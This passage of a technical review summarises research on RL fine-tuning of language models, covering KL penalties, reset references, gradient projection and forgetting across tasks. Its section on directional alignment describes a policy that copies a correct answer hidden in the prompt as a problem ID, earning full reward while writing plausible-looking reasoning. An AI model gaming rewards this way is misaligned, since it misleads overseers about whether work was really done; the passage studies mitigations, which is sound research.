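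This is evidence that the original starting model is not always the best anchor for preventing reward hacking. Resets let the policy move further from the starting model each round, and the true reward still ended higher in three of the four comparisons. The advantage was less consistent on AlpacaFarm, where resets beat the fixed penalty at 0.5 billion parameters but did slightly worse at 1.5 billion and 3 billion. These experiments did not test whether the policy kept its earlier abilities, which a reset reference protects less as the policy moves further from the starting model.

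### Restricting the direction of updates

A different restriction limits the direction in which the weights move. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary workshop paper, tests this restriction using a loophole from *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2025). The prompt for each mathematics problem begins with the correct answer, disguised as a problem ID. A policy can copy the answer and earn full reward without solving the problem, often while writing reasoning that looks plausible.

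Wang and colleagues had already trained one policy with the loophole and another without it, and the KL divergence from the starting model changed similarly in both. A KL limit loose enough for the second policy to learn would therefore have let the first learn to exploit the loophole.

Deng and colleagues looked at the direction of movement instead. The change in a weight matrix since the start of training, $\Delta W$, can be written as a sum of simple parts:

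$$\Delta W=\sum_i \sigma_i\,u_i v_i^{\top}$$

In each part, $v_i$ is a pattern in the layer's input, $u_i$ is the direction in which the output changes in response, and $\sigma_i$ is the size of the change. In an honest run, the largest part's output directions at steps 20 and 80 had an average similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. With the loophole, the average was about 0.2 lower, and in some layers the similarity fell below 0.1.

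Their method first trains the model briefly on clean supervised data and keeps the $K$ largest output directions of the resulting change. During reinforcement learning, it replaces each gradient $G$ with

$$G_{\parallel}=\sum_{i=1}^{K}\alpha_i\,u_i u_i^{\top}G,\qquad \alpha_i=\frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\sigma_j}$$

For example, suppose the method keeps two directions with sizes 3 and 1, so their weights are 0.75 and 0.25. A gradient with a component of 4 along each of them and 10 in other directions becomes 3 along the first, 1 along the second and 0 elsewhere.

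The experiment trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 24,379 problems and measured the true reward on problems without the loophole. The baselines included SAM, an earlier method that also favours flat optima.

| Method | Peak true reward | After one epoch | After two epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.00 |
| Gradient regularisation | 0.509 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| SAM | 0.525 | 0.44 | 0.00 |
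| Projection, $K=1$ | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| Projection, $K=5$ | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
| Projection, $K=10$ | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

Every run, including the baselines, had a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001. At that strength, a KL divergence of 1,000 nats would only cancel the reward for one correct answer, so the result is weak evidence about stronger penalties.

Gradient regularisation may well have failed because the exploit is a flat maximum of the kind that Ackermann and colleagues warned about, since copying an answer from the prompt works on every problem and with almost any wording. However, nobody measured the sharpness in these runs, and a different regularisation strength might have changed the outcome.

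The table shows better results for projection than a longer run would. With the batch size and number of samples that Deng and colleagues report, one epoch is about 95 steps, so the table stops at about step 190. They write that the policies with $K=5$ and $K=10$ remained free of hacking until step 200. Only the policy with $K=1$ avoided saturating the proxy reward for all 400 steps shown. Ordinary training saturated it within about 50 steps.

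Projection also shrinks the gradient, from a length of 11.5 to 3.2 in the example above. Slower learning may therefore account for part of the delay, depending on how the optimiser rescales gradients. The method also had information that the baselines lacked, because its trusted directions came from clean data. A developer who doesn't know about a loophole couldn't be sure that the warm-up data were free of it.

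### When the reward is the model's own confidence

The policy can also score its own outputs. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model for confidence in its own programs, hoping that confident answers are more often correct. They tried four measures of confidence, including the average log-probability of the tokens in a response. In their main experiments, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on 6,753 programming problems without a KL penalty and compared the results with training on real test cases.

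Rewarding confidence worked briefly. One version reached 16.6% accuracy on a coding benchmark at step 30, while training on real tests reached 15.4% at step 100. The models then learned to give shorter answers, which are easier to be confident about. By step 100, responses had shrunk from about 7,300 tokens to between 731 and 1,049, and they contained more repetition. Confidence had risen for both correct and incorrect programs. In the worst case, accuracy fell to 9.3% by step 200.

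Jin and colleagues also compared a KL coefficient of 0.005 with no penalty. They conclude that collapse appears inevitable with these rewards and that its speed depends particularly on the sampling temperature and the number of responses per prompt.

A simplified calculation shows why a KL penalty can fail here. Suppose the reward is the log-probability of the whole response under the current policy. The penalised objective is then

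$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[\log\pi]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\right]=(1-\beta)\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[\log\pi]+\beta\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}]$$

For any $\beta$ between 0 and 1, the best policy always gives the single response with the highest probability under the reference model. The penalty determines which response the policy collapses to but does not prevent the collapse. When $\beta$ is above 1, the policy keeps some variety in its responses.

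In the actual experiments, the reward was an average over tokens. If all responses have length $T$, this lowers the threshold from 1 to $1/T$, so a coefficient of 0.005 would be enough for responses longer than 200 tokens. But if training also divides rewards by their standard deviation, as GRPO does, and that deviation is 0.05, the threshold rises to $20/T$ and the same coefficient would be enough only above 4,000 tokens. A penalty that is strong enough for long responses could therefore become too weak as responses get shorter.

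Stopping confidence training before the collapse was more useful. When Jin and colleagues took a model from step 50 of that training and continued training it with real tests, it reached 15.1% accuracy, close to the 15.4% from using real tests throughout. A model taken from step 105, after the collapse, reached only 12.0% with the same further training.

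## Distance from the starting model as a predictor of forgetting

Most of the experiments so far measured how well a policy did on the task it was learning, but forgetting only shows up on other tasks. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) tested models on both and found that reinforcement learning caused much less forgetting than SFT. They also found that a model's KL divergence from its starting point, measured only on the new task, predicted how much it forgot on other tasks.

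### Comparing methods at equal performance

Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, an open 3-billion-parameter model, separately on mathematics problems, chemistry questions and tool use, which requires writing correct calls to software. In a fourth experiment, they trained OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter robot policy, to pick up a can in a simulator. The reinforcement learning runs used a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no KL penalty. In the language tasks, SFT used the same prompts. The researchers took its mathematics solutions from DeepSeek R1 and its chemistry answers from GPT-4o, keeping only the correct ones.

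To measure forgetting, they tested the language models on six unrelated benchmarks, including tests of general knowledge, instruction following and programming, and the robot policy on opening and closing drawers.

A model that learns little usually forgets little, so comparing one reinforcement learning run with one SFT run could be misleading. The researchers trained dozens of models with different learning rates and batch sizes, then compared the best retention each method achieved at each level of new-task performance. With reinforcement learning, scores on the old benchmarks barely changed as the model improved on the new task. SFT reached similar new-task scores only with substantial forgetting. The difference was largest in mathematics, where even small gains from SFT came with a sharp drop in old benchmark scores. The larger models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, started with better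 general abilities, but SFT on chemistry had the same trade-off at every size.

A model's benchmark score can also drop because it has picked up a new answer format. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore compared the models' internal representations of random Wikipedia paragraphs before and after training. On a scale where 1 means identical structure, similarity to the starting model was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after supervised fine-tuning.

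### KL divergence against other predictors

Language models are expensive to train hundreds of times, so the researchers built a small image task to study what determines forgetting. They first trained a three-layer network on 500 images of handwritten digits and 500 of clothing. For a digit, any label with the right parity counted as correct, so an image of a 4 could be labelled 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8. They then trained the network further on digits only and measured how much worse it became at classifying clothing.

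They compared reinforcement learning with two versions of SFT. One labelled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1, while the other randomly labelled each even digit 0 or 4 and each odd digit 1 or 5. Using about 500 runs and checkpoints per method, they fitted a quadratic curve relating forgetting to each of several measures. The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variation in forgetting that each curve explained.

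| Measure of change from the starting model | $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| Forward KL on the new task | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL on the new task | 0.93 |
| Total variation (half the summed absolute changes in probability) | 0.80 |
| Weight change, spectral norm | 0.58 |
| Activation change, L2 distance | 0.55 |
| Weight change, L1 distance | 0.34 |

Forward KL here takes the starting model as its first argument. Reverse KL, the usual choice for KL penalties, predicted forgetting nearly as well. All the training methods fell on the same curve, so at a given KL divergence, forgetting depended little on the method used. In the language models, the quadratic fit was weaker, with an $R^2$ of 0.71, which Shenfeld and colleagues attribute to noise in their estimates of KL divergence and accuracy.

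The relationship is surprising because KL divergence on digit images does not directly measure behaviour on clothing. The link must be the weights that the two tasks share. In single training steps, larger changes in KL divergence on digits tended to accompany updates that increased the error on clothing. The researchers say they cannot yet explain the mechanism.

### SFT with the closest correct labels

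If KL divergence matters more than the training algorithm, SFT should cause little forgetting when its labels keep the model close to the starting model. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this in the image task. For each image, they calculated the distribution over correct labels closest to the starting model's distribution. They called this the oracle distribution and drew SFT labels from it.

For example, suppose the starting model sees a 4 and gives each even digit a probability of 0.18 and each odd digit 0.02. The closest fully correct distribution gives each even digit 0.2, which is only 0.11 nats from the starting model in reverse KL. Choosing 0 or 4 with equal probability is 1.02 nats away, and always choosing 0 is 1.71 nats away. All three are always correct. The oracle follows the same rule as the filter result in an earlier section, removing the wrong answers and keeping the starting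 model's proportions among the rest. (The paper defines it with forward KL, which is strictly infinite when wrong labels have zero probability, but minimising over the correct labels alone gives the same answer.)

SFT with oracle labels forgot less than reinforcement learning and had the best trade-off in the experiment. In another test, SFT on labels produced by a model trained with reinforcement learning matched that model on both tasks. These results are stronger evidence than the fitted curve because the researchers changed the target distribution and saw forgetting change with it. But the oracle labels also agree with the network's existing predictions, so they may reduce forgetting by causing smaller or less conflicting updates, and the tests do not separate this explanation from an effect of KL divergence itself.

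### On-policy data or negative examples?

Reinforcement learning differs from SFT in two ways that could reduce forgetting. It trains on the model's own responses, and it pushes down the probability of bad ones. Shenfeld and colleagues separated the two on the chemistry task with four algorithms:

| | No negative examples | Negative examples |
|---|---|---|
| Responses from the current policy | 1–0 Reinforce | GRPO |
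| Responses from other models | SFT | SimPO |

1–0 Reinforce samples from the current policy and trains only on the correct responses. SimPO trains the policy to prefer correct responses over incorrect ones, which here came from an external model. 1–0 Reinforce behaved like GRPO, and SimPO behaved like SFT. The two on-policy methods, 1–0 Reinforce and GRPO, reached the same accuracy as SimPO and SFT with much smaller KL divergences. On this task, the source of the responses mattered more than whether training included negative examples.

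This contradicts an explanation by Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025) in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, a study of models that process both images and text. Shenfeld and colleagues describe that explanation as learning from negative examples. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, describe it as implicit regularisation by a particular advantage estimator, the rule that turns rewards into positive or negative weights on responses. The two descriptions overlap because subtracting the average reward gives below-average responses a negative weight.

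Chen and colleagues tested the explanation with REINFORCE, an older algorithm that multiplies each update by the reward. With rewards of 0 and 1, incorrect responses produce no update, so this is nearly the same test as 1–0 Reinforce. The target tasks were instruction following (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) and the Countdown arithmetic task. SFT used correct responses generated by a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. In each cell of the table, the first number is the gain on the target task and the second is the average drop on other tasks, both in percentage points. A negative drop means improvement.

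| Starting model and target task | SFT | REINFORCE | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, IFEval | 25.2 / 27.8 | 17.8 / 7.7 | 18.4 / 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 11.1 / 38.5 | 8.6 / −0.1 | 14.6 / −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Countdown | 25.5 / 36.4 | 7.5 / −0.8 | 60.4 / −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, IFEval | 24.2 / 5.6 | 5.7 / 2.9 | 17.0 / 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, MMLU | 9.4 / 14.6 | 6.4 / −0.6 | 8.4 / 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Countdown | 10.4 / 29.2 | 11.9 / −0.1 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

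REINFORCE caused far less forgetting than SFT in every row, so most of the protection does not depend on GRPO's advantage estimator, though the estimator may still help. When Llama was trained on instruction following, REINFORCE and GRPO produced nearly equal gains, but the drop was more than twice as large with REINFORCE. On some other tasks, REINFORCE produced much smaller gains than GRPO, which makes its low forgetting less informative. Neither group repeated the test on the kind of multimodal model that Lai and colleagues studied.

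### Why on-policy training tends to stay close

Shenfeld and colleagues offer a theoretical reason for the smaller divergences. With rewards of 0 and 1, they prove that under certain conditions policy-gradient training converges to

$$\pi^\dagger=\arg\min_{\pi}\;D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\quad\text{among policies that are always correct.}$$

The idea is that reinforcement learning repeatedly samples responses from the policy and makes the correct ones more likely. It therefore starts from answers the model already gives, whereas SFT may train on a style of answer that the model almost never produces.

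The proof requires the set of possible policies to have a particular geometric structure (an exponential family), which the researchers acknowledge neural networks generally lack. It also treats each update as if it matched the policy almost exactly to its own correct responses. Ordinary training takes small gradient steps, and a simple case shows the difference. Suppose a policy has a separate adjustable score for each response. If two correct responses have probabilities $a$ and $b$, and the policy is correct with total probability $V$, a small policy-gradient step changes the log-odds between them in proportion to

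$$(1-V)\,(a-b)$$

The more common correct response therefore becomes even more common relative to the rarer one. If the policy starts with 30% on one correct response, 10% on another and 60% on a wrong one, the ratio between the correct responses grows from 3:1 to about 24:1 by the time the policy is right 99% of the time. Its reverse KL from the start is then 1.02 nats. The minimum for any policy with that accuracy is 0.86, and moving all the correct probability to the rarer response would give 2.23. In this example, reinforcement learning stays fairly close to the start but does not reach the closest policy with that accuracy.

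### What runs without a KL penalty can support

The results in *RL's Razor* support keeping the KL divergence small on a new task, but they do not show that a KL penalty reduces forgetting, because the language and robot policies stayed close to their starting models without one. The paper lists a version of the image task with a penalty coefficient of 0.1 but does not discuss the penalty's effect.

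A good predictor can also stop predicting well once training targets it. In the experiments by Shenfeld and colleagues, differences in data, algorithm and learning rate caused KL divergence to vary. Penalizing KL divergence directly might reduce it on the new task without preventing most of the damage to other tasks.

Chen and colleagues tested the penalty directly by training Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters using GRPO, with a penalty coefficient of either 0.05 or 0. Models trained with and without the penalty had similar gains on the target task and similar drops on other tasks, except when Llama models learned instruction following. They tested only one nonzero coefficient on a few short tasks, so the penalty could still help in longer training, where an unpenalised policy may move much further from the starting model.

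They also measured forward KL for the two smaller models, using 100 test prompts per task. Self-SFT in the table means SFT on correct responses that the starting model generated before training. Each cell shows the KL divergence, then the average drop on other tasks in percentage points.

| Starting model and target task | Self-SFT | SFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, IFEval | 52.4 / 6.9 | 61.1 / 26.2 | 2.6 / 1.6 |
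| Llama 3.2 1B, MMLU | 39.3 / 34.6 | 48.4 / 28.9 | 4.1 / 0.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Countdown | 796.7 / 25.3 | 1254.7 / 24.2 | 70.6 / −0.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, IFEval | 25.0 / 3.0 | 47.8 / 6.2 | 1.5 / 0.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, MMLU | 3.0 / 14.0 | 9.2 / 11.9 | 0.4 / 0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, Countdown | 896.1 / 19.5 | 846.6 / 29.5 | 34.9 / 0.9 |

GRPO had the smallest divergence and the least forgetting in every row, as *RL's Razor* would predict. But the correlation between KL divergence and forgetting across all 18 runs was only 0.52 (a linear $R^2$ of 0.27). Using the logarithm of the divergence, which reduces the influence of the very large Countdown values, raises the correlation only to about 0.62.

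Much of that correlation comes from the gap between GRPO and the two kinds of SFT. When only Self-SFT and SFT are compared, the version with the larger divergence forgot less in four of the six rows. Divergences are even harder to compare across tasks. Self-SFT on MMLU produced a divergence of only 3.0 in the Qwen model but a 14-point drop, while GRPO on Countdown produced a divergence of 70.6 in the Llama model and no drop. A developer therefore could not apply a safe KL limit from one task to another. Later experiments on continual training found further cases where KL on the new task did not predict forgetting.

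### Why training on the model's own answers once is not enough

Self-SFT's poor results seem to conflict with the oracle test. Self-SFT filters the starting model's responses for correctness, which gives samples from the same kind of distribution that the oracle uses, yet it caused a 34.6-point drop when the 1-billion-parameter Llama model learned MMLU.

The measured divergence suggests that the trained model did not match that distribution. If training raises a model's accuracy from a third to 99% while keeping the proportions among correct answers and among wrong ones, the forward KL is only about 2.4 nats, compared with 39.3 for the Llama model. The image task has only ten labels, so training can learn the whole distribution. For language, Chen and colleagues sampled five responses per prompt and made two passes over the correct ones. A model can learn the wording of those few responses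 instead of the distribution they came from. When the researchers lowered the learning rate, Self-SFT forgot less but didn't reach the same target performance, even with more passes.

In Iterative-SFT, the current model wrote new responses at the start of each pass over the data and was trained on the correct ones. This matched or exceeded the target accuracy of ordinary SFT with little or no forgetting. SFT on responses saved from a GRPO run also caused much less forgetting than ordinary SFT, though slightly more than GRPO itself. Developers may therefore get most of the reduction in forgetting without generating new data at every training step.

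### Mode-seeking and mode-covering training

The low forgetting of reinforcement learning is also surprising because its objective might seem more likely than SFT's to make a model abandon old behaviour. SFT minimises a forward KL from its target distribution. Forward KL is often called mode-covering, because it heavily penalises a policy for missing any of the target's modes, or clusters of likely outputs. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimises a reverse KL to the best penalised policy. Reverse KL is called mode-seeking, because a policy can match one mode well and neglect the others.

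Chen and colleagues studied this using a target made of two bell curves on a line. The curve for the old behaviour was centred at −3 with a weight of 0.75, and the curve for the new behaviour was centred at 3.5 with a weight of 0.25. They measured learning and forgetting by how much the policy overlapped with each curve. Training with forward KL used samples from the new curve, while training with reverse KL used samples from the policy.

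In the first simulation, the policy was a single bell curve that started near the old behaviour. Increasing its overlap with the new behaviour by 0.9 required losing most of the old behaviour. As expected, the loss was slightly smaller with forward KL, which is mode-covering, than with reverse KL (0.64 versus 0.70).

The second simulation gave the policy two bell curves, one near the old behaviour and one centred at 0.5, some distance from the new behaviour. For the same gain of 0.9, forward KL lost 0.12 of the overlap with the old behaviour, while reverse KL largely preserved it. Under reverse KL, samples from the policy's old curve already fit the target, so they produce little change. Samples from the other curve fit better the further right they fall, so that curve moves towards 3.5. Under forward KL, every sample comes from the new behaviour, and the policy can fit those samples better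 by reducing the weight on its old curve.

A pretrained language model has many modes, so the second simulation is probably the better analogy. In that simulation, the policy's second curve began 3 units from the new behaviour, but when the researchers increased that distance to between 4 and 6, reverse KL began to cause forgetting too. Even reinforcement learning may therefore cause forgetting when a task is very unlike anything the model already does.

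### The target has to retain the old behaviour

Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, turned these simulations into a theory. They separate two kinds of forgetting: the policy can stop producing the old behaviour, or it can keep producing a distorted version of it. Let $w$ be the weight the policy gives to the old behaviour. If old and new outputs never overlap and the policy already represents both correctly, SFT on new data alone has the loss

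$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{new}\,\|\,\text{policy})=\log\frac{1}{1-w}$$

This loss is lowest at $w=0$. The model therefore abandons the old behaviour even though it could represent both perfectly. For reinforcement learning, they instead assume a target that keeps a fraction $\alpha$ of the old behaviour:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{policy}\,\|\,\text{target})=w\log\frac{w}{\alpha}+(1-w)\log\frac{1-w}{1-\alpha}$$

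This is lowest at $w=\alpha$, so the old behaviour survives.

The contrast depends on the assumed targets as well as the direction of the divergence. A KL divergence in either direction is zero only when the two distributions match, which gives the following best values of $w$:

| Target distribution | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| New behaviour only | 0 | 0 |
| Fraction $\alpha$ of old behaviour | $\alpha$ | $\alpha$ |

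Mode-seeking training would also erase the old behaviour if its target contained only new behaviour. Conversely, Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan prove that SFT retains the old behaviour if some of the training data comes from it. If 10% of the data is old, the best policy gives the old behaviour a weight of 10%.

The optimal policy in reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily preserve the old behaviour. Suppose the starting model gives the old behaviour a weight of 0.75, and the reward is 0 for old outputs and 1 for new ones. With a KL penalty coefficient of 1, the optimal policy gives the old behaviour a weight of 0.52. With a coefficient of 0.05, the weight falls to about six in a billion. When the penalty is this weak, the old behaviour survives only if it also earns reward.

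The theory gives a similar result for TTT-Discover, which trains a model on a single hard problem while the model tries to solve it. Its objective gives extra weight to the highest rewards and includes a KL penalty towards a reference model. If the old and new behaviours overlap and the new one earns more, the old one disappears completely unless the penalty exceeds a threshold. For two equally common behaviours four standard deviations apart, with rewards of 0 and 1 and a reward multiplier of 1 in the exponential, the threshold is about 0.08.

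Distortion of the old behaviour is easier to avoid. When the old behaviour is already correct and the target retains it, minimising reverse KL changes it only through outputs that could belong to either behaviour. The bound on this effect shrinks roughly as $e^{-\delta^2/8}$, where $\delta$ is the distance between the two behaviours in standard deviations. This factor is 0.14 at a distance of 4 and 0.0003 at 8.

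Small batches can still cause problems if the old behaviour has become rare. If its weight is 1%, a batch of 64 samples from the policy has a 53% chance of containing no old behaviour, and the update is then based only on the new behaviour. Replacing 5% of the samples with stored examples of old behaviour reduces that chance to 2%. Reweighting the samples keeps the average update the same.

The theory leaves out prompts, so old and new behaviours share a single probability distribution. A real model translates in response to some prompts and summarises in response to others, and it can learn one without making the other less likely. The theory is therefore most relevant when the old and new behaviours are alternative responses to the same prompt. It does not explain how training on one set of prompts damages the model's responses to another.

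### Making a model withstand later fine-tuning

Forgetting can also happen after a developer finishes training a model, when someone else fine-tunes it for another purpose. In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026) trained Mistral and several Qwen models for safety, then fine-tuned them on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They varied the learning rate, the number of passes over the data, and whether fine-tuning changed all the weights or only a small added set (LoRA).

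Safety and helpfulness scores both fell as the KL divergence from the safety-trained model grew. At about 0.3 nats per token, helpfulness nearly collapsed in all the models. Larger models lost less at a given divergence. Shenfeld and colleagues found no benefit from size in their SFT experiments, but they plotted forgetting against new-task accuracy instead of KL divergence.

Sabbaghi and colleagues then changed the original training so that later movement would do less damage. Their method, FRPO, assumes that later fine-tuning could produce any policy $Q$ within an average KL divergence $\rho$ of the trained policy $\pi$, and it maximises the reward of the worst one:

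$$\max_\pi\;\min_{Q:\;D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,\pi)\le\rho}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim Q}\big[r(x,y)\big]$$

The usual KL penalty towards the reference model is subtracted from this objective. The worst policy has the same form as the best policy under a KL penalty, but with the sign of the reward reversed, so $Q(y)\propto\pi(y)\,e^{-r(y)/\lambda}$. Treating $\lambda$ as a setting that the developer chooses gives a simpler objective:

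$$-\lambda\,\log\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[e^{-r(x,y)/\lambda}\big]$$

When $\lambda$ is very large, this is close to the ordinary average reward. When $\lambda$ is small, occasional bad responses lower the score much more. Suppose one model earns a safety reward of 1 on 90% of responses and 0 on the rest, and another always earns 0.85. The first has the higher average, but with $\lambda=0.2$ it scores only 0.45, while the second still scores 0.85. Unlike the second model, the first produces unsafe responses that later fine-tuning could make more common.

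For safety training, the researchers used $\lambda=0.2$. After later fine-tuning on general instructions or mathematics, FRPO models refused more harmful requests than models trained with GRPO. The difference was larger for Mistral than for Qwen. After fine-tuning on GSM8K, the Mistral FRPO model scored 56.2% on that test, compared with 55.5% for its GRPO counterpart, so the FRPO models' higher refusal rates were not due to learning less from the later training. Scores for general knowledge, instruction following and coding were also similar.

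The method also helped preserve mathematical ability. Sabbaghi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B to about 73% on the MATH500 test, then fine-tuned it to write code:

| Original training | MATH500 before | MATH500 after | Coding test after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 73.0% | 42.3% | 62.5% |
| FRPO, $\lambda=10$ | 73.0% | 44.5% | 62.2% |
| FRPO, $\lambda=2$ | 73.0% | 64.5% | 62.4% |
| FRPO, $\lambda=0.1$ | 71.6% | 54.6% | 61.7% |

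The best $\lambda$ for mathematics was ten times larger than for safety. The researchers had predicted this from the rule $\lambda\approx\mathrm{std}(r)/\sqrt{2\rho}$, because the rewards in mathematics varied about ten times as much. The rule is less exact than this match makes it seem, because $\rho$ is the divergence of a whole response, but they used the divergence per token. At 0.3 nats per token, a 100-token response has a divergence of 30 nats, and the rule would give a $\lambda$ of about 0.01 for the safety rewards instead of 0.09.

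These experiments show that fine-tuning to the same KL divergence can do very different amounts of damage, depending on how a developer trained the starting model. In 48 settings where Mistral was fine-tuned further, models trained with FRPO kept more of their safety reward than those trained with GRPO across the range of divergences, including small ones. Sabbaghi and colleagues found that a weaker KL penalty during the original safety training, which let the model move further from its reference, helped FRPO find policies that lost less of their reward in later fine-tuning.

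## Forgetting that a KL penalty on the new task misses

Developers compute a KL penalty on prompts from the current training set, but forgetting shows up on other inputs. Let $f(x)$ be the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model on input $x$. Let $p_{\mathrm{new}}(x)$ and $p_{\mathrm{old}}(x)$ be that input's share of the new training data and of an old task. Since $f$ is never negative,

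$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathrm{old}}[f(x)]\;\le\;\left(\max_x\frac{p_{\mathrm{old}}(x)}{p_{\mathrm{new}}(x)}\right)\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathrm{new}}[f(x)]$$

If 1% of the new prompts come from the old task, in their usual proportions, the ratio is at most 100. An average divergence of 0.01 nats on the new data could then mean an average divergence of as much as 1 nat on the old task. If the new data contain no old prompts, the ratio is infinite and the inequality doesn't limit divergence on the old task. Any protection then depends on the weights that the tasks share. *RL's Razor* found that divergence on the new task often correlated with forgetting anyway, but that correlation can break down.

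### Skills that an agent loses before it needs them

This kind of forgetting can happen within a single task. *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (Wołczyk, Cupiał et al., 2024) studied agents that play video games or control simulated robots, using networks with at most a billion parameters. It divides a task's states into close ones, which the agent meets from the start, and far ones, which it reaches only after some progress. Training on close states changes weights that the agent also uses in far ones. Until the agent reaches the far states, it collects no data there to correct the damage, so it may lose skills before it needs them.

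This happens in two situations. In the first, the pretrained agent can handle far states but not close ones. For example, one robot had to hammer in a nail, push an object, remove a bolt and push an object around a wall. Its pretrained policy could do only the last two. During ordinary fine-tuning, its success rate on the final stage fell to zero within 100,000 steps, and overall it did no better than a robot trained from scratch. In the second situation, the agent is a slightly flawed copy of an expert, and small early mistakes keep it from reaching the later states.

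Wołczyk and colleagues compared several ways of retaining skills. Two of them use the same divergence from the pretrained policy $\pi_*$ on different states:

$$\text{kickstarting: }\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_*(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid s))\big]\qquad \text{behavioural cloning: }\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{B}}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_*(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid s))\big]$$

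Kickstarting uses the states that the current policy visits, as the usual KL penalty does, but puts the pretrained policy first in the KL divergence. Behavioural cloning uses a stored set $\mathcal{B}$ of states from pretraining. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) penalises the squared change in each weight, multiplied by an estimate of how strongly that weight affects the pretrained policy's outputs.

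NetHack, a dungeon game with randomly generated levels, was the hardest test. The starting policy had learned to imitate 115 billion steps of play by AutoAscend, a rule-based program. It scored just over 5,000, the best for a neural network, but it rarely left the first level, so all later levels were far states.

| Method | Where it restricts the policy | Result on NetHack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | nowhere | score fell and did not recover |
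| EWC | on the weights, not on particular states | better than ordinary fine-tuning, but deteriorated after some training |
| Behavioural cloning | stored states from the expert's games | second best, above the previous record |
| Kickstarting | states the current policy visits | best, at over 10,000 points |

A fourth method, which keeps old experience in the training data, did not suit the algorithm they used for NetHack.

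The best score therefore came from a penalty on the states that the policy visited during fine-tuning. The researchers suggest that this was enough because the agent started as a close copy of an expert. But kickstarting preserved one skill poorly, solving the Sokoban puzzle that appears deeper in the dungeon. Solving it brings no immediate reward but unlocks equipment that matters later. The agent met no Sokoban levels early in training, so the penalty did not apply to them, whereas behavioural cloning kept training the agent on the puzzle using stored games.

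Kickstarting failed completely on the robot task and on Montezuma's Revenge, another video game. In both, the pretrained policy had never learned to act in the close states, and the penalty pulled the agent towards that policy's useless behaviour. Behavioural cloning left the agent free to learn in those states, and the robot completed all four stages 80% of the time. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent lost much of its skill in the first room it knew from pretraining during ordinary fine-tuning. It returned to that room after about 20 million steps and began to relearn it, but never matched the pretrained policy.

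### Five new tasks in a row

With language models, the developer usually chooses the prompts, so a similar gap appears when one training task follows another. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* that earlier benchmarks made forgetting look mild. Lai and colleagues had used datasets released two to seven years before the model they trained, so the model might have seen similar material in pretraining. Another study's conclusions were based on a single jigsaw task.

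Their own benchmark, MRCL, has five tasks that combine images and text, from datasets released between May and October 2025. The researchers chose tasks on which a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model did badly before training and generally assigned low probability to the correct answers. They trained this model on the tasks one after another. The table shows its accuracy before training and at the end of the sequence. The KL penalty had a coefficient of 0.04. CPO is the researchers' proposed remedy.

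| Task | Training examples | Before training | GRPO | GRPO with KL penalty | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical images | 1,400 | 48.7% | 60.6% | 58.2% | 68.9% |
| Shortest routes through a map | 1,500 | 20.8% | 15.3% | 32.7% | 73.7% |
| Geometry | 5,300 | 39.1% | 56.2% | 62.2% | 65.7% |
| Jigsaws | 6,000 | 24.8% | 66.5% | 60.3% | 78.5% |
| Financial charts | 8,000 | 39.0% | 43.7% | 47.4% | 49.8% |

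Under GRPO, accuracy on routes ended lower than before any training, although the model had trained on that task. Each cell in the next table gives the average accuracy over all five tasks, first as measured just after training on each task, then at the end of the sequence. GSPO is a variant of GRPO that clips the probability ratio of a whole response instead of each token.

| Method | 2 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion |
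|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 57.5 → 35.3 | 62.8 → 40.3 | 62.6 → 42.6 |
| GRPO | 55.9 → 44.3 | 59.3 → 48.5 | 66.1 → 56.6 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 48.8 → 42.3 | 58.7 → 52.2 | not run |
| GSPO | 64.7 → 49.9 | 70.1 → 55.9 | 69.4 → 55.6 |
| CPO | 65.3 → 53.8 | 69.7 → 67.3 | 69.2 → 67.5 |

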